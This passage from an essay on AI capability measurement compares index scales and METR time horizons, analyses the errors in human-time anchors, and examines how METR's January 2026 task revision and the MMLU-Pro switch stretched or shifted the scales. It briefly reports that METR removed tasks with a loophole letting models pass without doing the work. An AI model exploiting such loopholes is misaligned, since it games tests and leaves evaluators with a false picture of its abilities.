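CAISI's scale is harder to compare with the other two because few models have published scores on both it and either of them. If we take 800 as GPT-5's CAISI score and treat GPT-5.5 as equivalent to GPT-5.5 Pro, which Epoch AI puts at 161.7, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is 460 points on CAISI's scale and 11.7 on the ECI, or about 39 CAISI points per ECI point. We can't tell from these two models whether the scales space other models the same way, because a straight line fits any two points.

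The ratio of a later slope to an earlier one does not depend on a scale's zero or unit, and neither does a lag in months. If one scale is A times another plus B, every slope on it is A times as steep, so the ratio is the same on both. This only works if the scales are related by a straight line. Suppose capability grows by a steady 14 points a year on one scale, and another scale stretches every distance above 150 by 20%. The second scale would show growth speeding up from 14 to 16.8 points a year when models pass 150. The AECI may stretch the upper range in this way, which is another reason to check Anthropic's acceleration against public scores.

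A threshold stated in points depends on the scale's zero and unit. The AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI progress, places an AI that can automate coding at 183 on the public index. Anthropic's best internal model in November had an AECI of 186.3, which appears to exceed that threshold. The commenter below Lifland's post used the gap between Fable 5.2's two scores to convert 186.3 to about 180 on the public index, which is below the threshold. That conversion relies on a single model and assumes that the gap stays the same at higher scores.

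A more reliable conversion would use perhaps 20 models, from weak to strong, that both institutions had tested at the same settings. Some could determine the conversion and the rest could check it. Epoch AI took a step in this direction in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by rescaling another index to match its own at the same two anchor models. CAISI and Anthropic could do the same by publishing their scores for those two models and a range of others, without revealing any test questions.

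## Scales tied to human performance

The average AI model soon becomes outdated as a standard of comparison. Human abilities change much more slowly, and most readers have some idea of what a professional can do in an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) therefore expresses the ability of AI models in human working time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

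### Difficulty in human minutes

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes 3 seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing graphics-chip code to speed up a trading program takes 8 hours. Professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and for most tasks the length t is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If two people succeed in 20 and 80 minutes, t is 40 minutes.

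Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

This is the two-parameter model of item response theory with two changes. The difficulty of a task is the logarithm of its human time, so METR knows it before any AI model attempts the task. The slope β belongs to the AI model, whereas discrimination belongs to the item. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the time horizon. In terms of odds, the formula becomes

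odds of success = (h / t)^β

Suppose a model completes 80% of 10-minute tasks and 20% of 160-minute tasks. Its odds of success are 4 on the short tasks and 1/4 on the long ones. The odds fall 16-fold as the length rises 16-fold, so β is 1. The odds fall to 1 at 40 minutes, which is the model's time horizon. The curve also predicts 67% success on 20-minute tasks and 33% on 80-minute tasks. A real fit uses all the tasks and gives less weight to those that closely resemble others. The estimated time horizon for OpenAI's o1 was 39 minutes.

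A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a horizon of 40 minutes does not mean a 50% chance of success on every 40-minute task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeds on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest.

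METR bases each task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it, so it can calculate each model's horizon separately. Adding a new model cannot change an old model's score, whereas it can in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Old models also don't have to attempt the new tasks, because human completion times link the old and new tasks. This link holds if the people timed on the new tasks are about as fast as those timed on the old ones.

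### Whose minutes?

METR's testers had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended highly ranked universities, but they did not know the software they were working on. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real repairs from one of METR's own projects, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so a time horizon is closer to how long a newcomer would take than to how long an experienced employee would.

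METR also leaves out failed attempts. Some testers gave up because they were bored or could earn more on another task, and those failures are weak evidence of difficulty. But if most people fail a task and only the fastest finish it, the recorded time is too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account, and the AI models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

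The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. We would expect this from the formula, because if every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. Such an error moves the zero of the logarithmic scale without changing its unit, as the move from paper to computer did in TIMSS.

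An error that grows with the length of the task does change the unit. Suppose the testers who did METR's one-minute tasks would have needed 16 hours for its eight-hour tasks, and the error grows evenly in between. The range from one-minute to eight-hour tasks then covers 9.9 doublings instead of 8.9, and a doubling time of 7 months should be 6.3 months. ErnestScribbler suspects an error of this kind, because stronger testers may have worked on the harder tasks, but lacked the data to check. The long tasks also have the fewest measurements. When it enlarged its task set in January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

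### Which tasks?

Two benchmarks with human times are not automatically on one scale. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs, comes with estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues used these estimates to calculate a second set of horizons:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks, minutes | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified, minutes |
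|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

From GPT-4 to o1, the time horizon grew less than fivefold on METR's tasks and 43-fold on SWE-bench Verified, so no constant factor converts horizons on one into horizons on the other. The estimates of how long people need for the easy SWE-bench repairs were probably too low. METR's testers attempted four repairs estimated to take under 15 minutes, and needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

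Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen. It estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Reports should therefore state the domain of a horizon, just as they state the subject and grade of a TIMSS score.

### Is every doubling equally hard?

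In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time humans need for a task makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. They used the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks to jointly estimate how hard each task was for AI and a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time.

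The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's set is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. One possible reason is that human time on short tasks includes a lot of overhead. In the recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of a 5- to 15-minute task reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

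Nguyen and Fithian estimate ability without converting difficulty back into minutes. Their estimates agree almost perfectly with METR's published horizons once both are on a comparable scale (R² = 0.996), so METR's numbers seem to track ability well even in the range where the label in minutes is misleading.

### From index points to minutes

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* connects the two kinds of scale. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability score C and a time horizon from METR, and fitted a straight line between C and the logarithm of the horizon. They used about 60% of the models for the fit and the others to check it. The result, in minutes, was

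time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. At the spacing of the ECI's two anchor models, each ECI point lengthens the horizon by about 17%, and 4.5 points double it. The table compares the formula with METR's measurements.

| Model | C | Horizon from the formula, minutes | METR's horizon, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 8 | 18 |
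| o1 | 2.28 | 46 | 39 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 110 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 137 |

The agreement is evidence that an index built from dozens of benchmarks and a measure built from one set of software tasks reflect much the same thing. The evidence is weaker than an R² of 0.85 suggests, because both measures rise with release date, and almost any two measures of AI progress from these years would be correlated. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone, the hardest part of the science test GPQA, gave an R² of 0.75. A stricter test would compare models released at about the same time.

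The fit also cannot show that the human times are accurate. If they were all three times too long, the constant −4.58 would change but the R² would stay the same.

### People as test-takers on the Epoch index

In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI put people on Epoch AI's scale. They entered benchmark results for nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as if each group were another AI model. To get a sensible result on a single axis, they had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy, such as the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI.

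Suppose an average person solves 90% of a set of puzzles and a model solves 40%. On a science test, after allowing for guessing, the person scores 10% and the model 80%. If every item has a discrimination of 1, the puzzles put the person 2.6 logits ahead, and the science test puts the model 3.6 logits ahead. Changing the difficulty of either test would not reconcile these results, because difficulty cancels out when two test-takers are compared on the same items. Invariance fails here because the puzzles are easier than the science test for people but harder for AI models, so the items have no single order of difficulty.

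The researchers then gave every test-taker four abilities, which they called fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks), and legacy question answering. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores far better than the single axis, but the position of the best models now depended on the ability:

- In science, they were above every human group. The best model scored 95% on GPQA Diamond and the experts 81%.
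- In agentic tasks, they were reaching the level of skilled generalists in the summer of 2026.
- In fluid intelligence, they had probably passed average people but not experts.
- In legacy question answering, people came out ahead, but only because nobody had run those old tests on recent models.

The main weakness is that only 6% of the possible scores exist. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation gave different ability estimates. The researchers required the calculation to rate experts at least as high as generalists on everything, and nudged it towards rating each new model in a family above the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups much lower on agentic tasks than the other six did. The human groups' position is therefore too uncertain to keep the scale fixed.

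### Rating what a task demands

Another approach sets the difficulty of a task without using test-takers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 written rubrics, each for one kind of demand a task can make. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on these rubrics, lists demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. A language model, GPT-4o, rates each task from 0 to 5 on every rubric. A history question might get a 4 for knowledge of social science and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

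Each of these scales measures a model's ability by how its success rate falls as the demand rises, much as a time horizon measures it by how success falls on tasks that take humans longer. This gives a profile of abilities, each in units described in the rubric.

To test the ratings, the researchers trained a separate predictor, which they call an assessor, to forecast from a task's ratings whether a given AI model would pass it. They did this for 15 language models on 63 kinds of task. The forecasts were better than those of predictors that used the task's text, and the advantage was largest for tasks and benchmarks that were not in the training data. The advantage on unseen tasks matters most for a lasting scale, because new tests are made of such tasks. These results do not show that the ratings will predict as well for later generations of models.

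In principle, an evaluator could place a new benchmark on these scales in an afternoon, even if it shares no items with earlier benchmarks and no model has been tested on both. But the link between benchmarks then depends on GPT-4o's ratings of the tasks. If a different model replaces GPT-4o and rates the same tasks slightly higher, every AI model tested on the new tasks will look more capable. Evaluators could detect the difference by having both raters score the same tasks, provided GPT-4o is still available.

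### Levels described in words

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, first published in June 2025, rate AI against descriptions that are not based on scores. They cover nine areas, including language, problem solving and manipulation of objects, with five levels in each. The fifth level corresponds to the full range of human ability in that area. Experts assign a level by comparing the available evidence with the descriptions. In the first edition, they placed AI at level 3 in language and level 2 in problem solving.

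These levels resemble the TIMSS International Benchmarks, but TIMSS measures trends with the underlying scores, so it can rewrite its descriptions in every cycle. The OECD's descriptions are themselves the scale, so any change in their wording, or in how strictly experts read them, changes the measurement. Five levels are also too few to show how fast AI is improving, since a model can improve a great deal without reaching the next level. The levels are better suited to giving policymakers a rough idea of what AI can do.

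### Tasks that nobody has timed

Scales tied to human performance work best where people can still do the tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Harder tasks can extend the range for a while, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

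Timing people on much longer tasks soon becomes impractical. The attempts for the original task set took 2,529 hours. Four attempts at each of 30 month-long tasks, at 167 working hours a month, would take about 20,000 hours. Often, more than half of the attempts at long tasks fail, so the real total would be higher. If nobody can complete a task, it has no human completion time.

Evaluators can extrapolate instead, as Ho and colleagues did when they converted their forecast for October 2028 into a horizon of 17 weeks. This assumes that the relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI continues in a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must, and they found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which shows that the relationship is not always a straight line.

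Instead of timing people, *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how long a task would take them from how well AI models do on it, which avoids running a new human study for every benchmark. But this makes the human times depend on AI models, when the reason for using them was to have a measure independent of those models.

A third option is to define an AI's horizon as the task length at which it and people succeed equally often. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so the two success curves can be almost parallel, and a small change in either then moves the crossing point enormously. The essay *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* calculates the figure in its title this way. If properly motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the same method would give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes.

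The human reference can also change while people can still do the tasks. METR let the testers on its seven longest research tasks use AI tools, and professionals may soon be unwilling to work without them. An hour of skilled work in 2030 would then produce more than an hour in 2024, and new tasks would take testers less time than equally difficult old ones did. METR could measure this change by having each new group of testers repeat some old tasks under the new conditions. Those tasks would then serve as trend items for people.

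Evaluators could keep the benefits of human times without depending on them by using a simpler version of Nguyen and Fithian's method. It first estimates ability and difficulty from the AI results alone, then relates difficulty to human time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this version performed nearly as well as their main models. Evaluators could publish the ability scores as the lasting scale and mark the human times beside them, as item maps do with sample questions. Above the longest task that people have completed, the scale would continue without those marks, and its unit would depend entirely on the links between successive tests.

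## What happened when AI benchmarks were revised

METR places a new task on its scale by how long people take to do it, so in theory it can change its tasks without changing what an hour on the scale means. In January 2026, it replaced its first set of measurements, Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1 and retested some of the old models. The models were the same, so any change in their horizons beyond random noise had to come from the revision.

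### METR's revision of January 2026

METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks, added 73 and revised another 53. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or a loophole that let a model pass without doing the work. For 26 tasks, METR changed the time listed for a human to complete them, which moves a task on the scale even if the task stays the same. The remaining 102 tasks did not change and make up 45% of the new set of 228, almost the same share as the trend items in the 2023 TIMSS fourth-grade mathematics test.

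METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed changes to the software through which a model uses tools, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. METR's comparison table gives both horizons for seven models:

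| Model | Old version, minutes | New version, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Measuring tasks by human completion time did not keep the scale fixed when the benchmark was revised. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew 54-fold in the old version and 91-fold in the new one. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 2.1 times GPT-5's in the old version and 1.5 times in the new one, but mixing the versions by comparing Opus's new figure with GPT-5's old one gives 2.3 times.

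METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is an exception, since its new estimate is below its old interval, which began at 4.0 minutes. Falling within the old intervals is a lenient test, because they allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while the old and new sets share most of their tasks. METR makes the same point about its trend estimates.

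METR explains that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new set better and the change in what the tasks measure acceptable. The new set gives more precise results for strong models. For example, the upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### Tasks or software?

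When NAEP changed several things at once in 1986, it could not tell which of them had lowered its reading scores. METR avoided this problem by running three models with every combination of old and new tasks and software. The horizons are in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
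| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

With the old tasks and software, o3's horizon was 10 times GPT-4o's. Changing only the software raised the ratio to 13, changing only the tasks raised it to 19, and changing both raised it to about 24. Most of the increase in the ratio therefore came from the tasks. The first GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% on the new tasks, and the software cannot explain that drop because METR still ran the model with the old software.

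The software affected some models more than others. In a comparison of five models on the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, while the other three showed no clear difference. Applying the same correction to every model would therefore have been wrong.

METR did not use the 102 unchanged tasks as trend items, but others could, because it published the data for both versions. They would calculate each model's horizon from those tasks alone, before and after the revision. If those horizons stayed the same, the added, removed and revised tasks would account for the change between versions.

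### A shift or a stretch

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Fabricio Costa fitted a straight line to the old and new horizons of seven models on a logarithmic scale:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If the slope β is 1, the revision multiplies every horizon by the same factor. This shifts the zero of the logarithmic scale without changing its unit, so the doubling time stays the same, as it does when the human times have a constant error.

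Costa's slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. With that slope, a tenfold gap between two models becomes a 16-fold gap. Each old doubling becomes 1.206 doublings, so a doubling time of 7 months falls to 5.8 months even though no model has improved. Adding or subtracting a constant cannot undo this change of unit.

The seven pairs in METR's January table give a slope of 1.26. Costa may have used later figures, because METR corrected a mistake in March in its regularization, the part of the calculation that limits extreme estimates. METR's own trends changed by a similar amount. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, or 26% more doublings a year, although the two trends are based on slightly different sets of models.

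However, the evidence for a uniform stretch is weak because it depends on two of the seven models in METR's table, both versions of GPT-4. Costa removed one model at a time and got slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, but this always left at least one version of GPT-4 in place. Without both, the slope is 1.03, and the revision looks like a simple lengthening of horizons by about 23%. A stretch is still possible, because the remaining five models are so close together that the 95% interval for their slope runs from about 0.6 to 1.5.

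The GPT-4 results may be especially unreliable because both models' horizons lie between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI. If a model is almost as likely to pass an 8-minute task as a 4-minute one, a few extra failures can halve its horizon. The revision may therefore have stretched the lower part of the scale and only shifted the rest.

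Costa's method is biased in the other direction because it treats the old horizons as exact. Random error in them tends to flatten the fitted line, so the true slope could be somewhat steeper than 1.206. Costa presents the line as a diagnostic, not a full statistical model, and the work is a single-author preprint.

An error in METR's unit would affect many results. Costa's audit covers 62 selected AI systems and contains 71 quantitative results other than model releases. Of these, 52 come from Time Horizon 1.1 and share tasks, software and a fitting procedure, so they can all be wrong in the same way. Costa calculates that the whole record is as concentrated as if it came from fewer than two equally represented sources.

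### Scores carried over without a link

METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. To estimate the trend since 2019, it combined their old time horizons with the new ones for later models. The doubling time for this mixed series was 196 days, the same as before the revision.

This agreement is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the three earliest models have the same horizons in both series. If the new tasks had lowered these weak models' horizons as they lowered GPT-4's, the early trend would have been steeper. METR says this is why it cannot directly compare growth over the whole period.

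Readers can also confuse the versions by accident. METR kept both on its website and labelled them clearly, but the explanatory text on the same page still listed GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes, its value in the old version. Its value in the new version is 3 hours and 34 minutes, according to the January table. Figures can also differ within the same version. METR's January figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, while Lewis's figure in August was 293, probably because of the correction in March.

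Some revisions, such as a change of grader, have no version number. Many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, and Costa cites research in which the same answers received different scores when the researchers replaced the grader. An evaluator can link the scores from before and after such a change by having both graders score the same stored answers, without running the tested models again.

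### Harder tasks in November 2026

By the spring of 2026, the best models could do most of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, so METR responded with harder tasks. On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

METR also added tasks that call for judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks probably measure something different from the older software tasks, so they need a separate scale.

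The experience of January shows that horizons on the old and new tasks can be compared reliably only if models with known horizons have also taken the new tasks and kept roughly the same horizons. Without that check, a 27-hour horizon on the new tasks is not necessarily 2.25 times as long as the roughly 12-hour horizon Claude Opus 4.6 had on the previous ones. The most useful models for the check would be those with old horizons of about 2 to 12 hours, because weaker models would fail nearly all the new tasks and METR considered its old measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

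The doubling time also depends on whether the earlier models were retested on the new tasks. If every model in the trend was tested on them, the change of tasks cannot have affected the doubling time. If the earlier models kept their old horizons, some of the growth could come from the revision. For example, if the new tasks raise every measured horizon by 30%, a trend that switches to them halfway would include an extra 0.38 doublings, or about six weeks of apparent progress at the current pace.

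Without a link across both of METR's revisions, nobody can tell from Cotra's forecast and the November figure whether progress was faster or slower than she expected. In mid-January 2026, two weeks before the first revision, she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The November figure was 27 hours, but METR had changed its tasks twice since her forecast. Extending the line through all seven models in the January table converts 24 hours on the old version to 55 on the new one, while the line through the five recent models gives 32. Both lines extend far beyond the data, and neither allows for the second change of tasks in November.

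### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

METR revised an existing test, whereas MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU with a harder one. Costa compared the scores of six models tested on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and found that the slope of the line relating the two sets of scores depended heavily on how the scores were expressed. When they were expressed as logits, the slope was 0.976, close to a simple shift. When they were expressed as logarithms of the percentages, it was 1.984, which looks like a doubling of every distance between models.

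An example shows how one relationship can produce such different slopes. Suppose the new test is exactly one logit harder for every model. A model that scores 70% on the old test then scores 46% on the new one, and a model that scores 90% on the old test scores 77%. The two models are the same distance apart in logits on both tests, but the gap in percentage points grows from 20 to 31 because the harder test moves both scores away from 100%. The table compares the slopes in this example with Costa's. The probit scale is similar to the logit scale but uses the bell curve instead of the logistic curve.

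| How the scores are expressed | Slope in the example | Costa's slope |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.00 | 0.976 |
| Probit | 1.09 | 1.043 |
| Percentage | 1.53 | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 2.02 | 1.984 |

Costa's four slopes follow almost the same pattern, as we would expect if MMLU-Pro were mainly a harder test with about the same unit in logits. This is a reason to convert scores to logits before linking them, as item response theory does, rather than compare percentages.

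However, the data cannot confirm that the two tests share the same unit. The 95% interval for the logit slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so MMLU-Pro could compress the distances between models by about a fifth or stretch them by about a sixth. Even a slope near 1 would not prove that the tests measure the same ability, because the scores of six models that differ greatly in general strength could correlate strongly across two quite different tests. Costa therefore treats the comparison as a stress test of the method, not as a link that others should use.

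### How many models a link needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Costa calculated the power of both comparisons to detect a slope other than 1:

| | METR's two versions | MMLU and MMLU-Pro (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Models in common | 7 | 6 |
| Observed slope | 1.206 | 0.976 |
| Smallest departure from 1 with 80% power | 0.252 | 0.248 |
| Power at the observed departure | 63% | 6% |
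| Models needed to detect a departure of 0.10 | 31 | 23 |

Neither comparison could reliably detect a stretch much smaller than 25%. For MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the power to detect the observed slope was barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

A revision that stretches the scale by 10% would be easy to overlook but could still matter, because errors in the unit multiply from one revision to the next. After three such revisions, steady progress would appear 33% faster than on the original scale.

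The figures of 23 and 31 models assume the same noise and spread of scores as in the existing comparisons. Costa points out that a better choice of models can change these figures substantially. The models in METR's table had old horizons from 5 minutes to nearly 5 hours, a range of about six doublings. If the models covered twice as many doublings and the relationship stayed linear, about 10 models would be enough instead of 31. METR would need to include much weaker models to cover that range, and it left those out in January.

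Evaluators also have to run older models while those models are still available. METR tested the first GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks before it had finished changing its software, and neither model was available by the time the change was complete.
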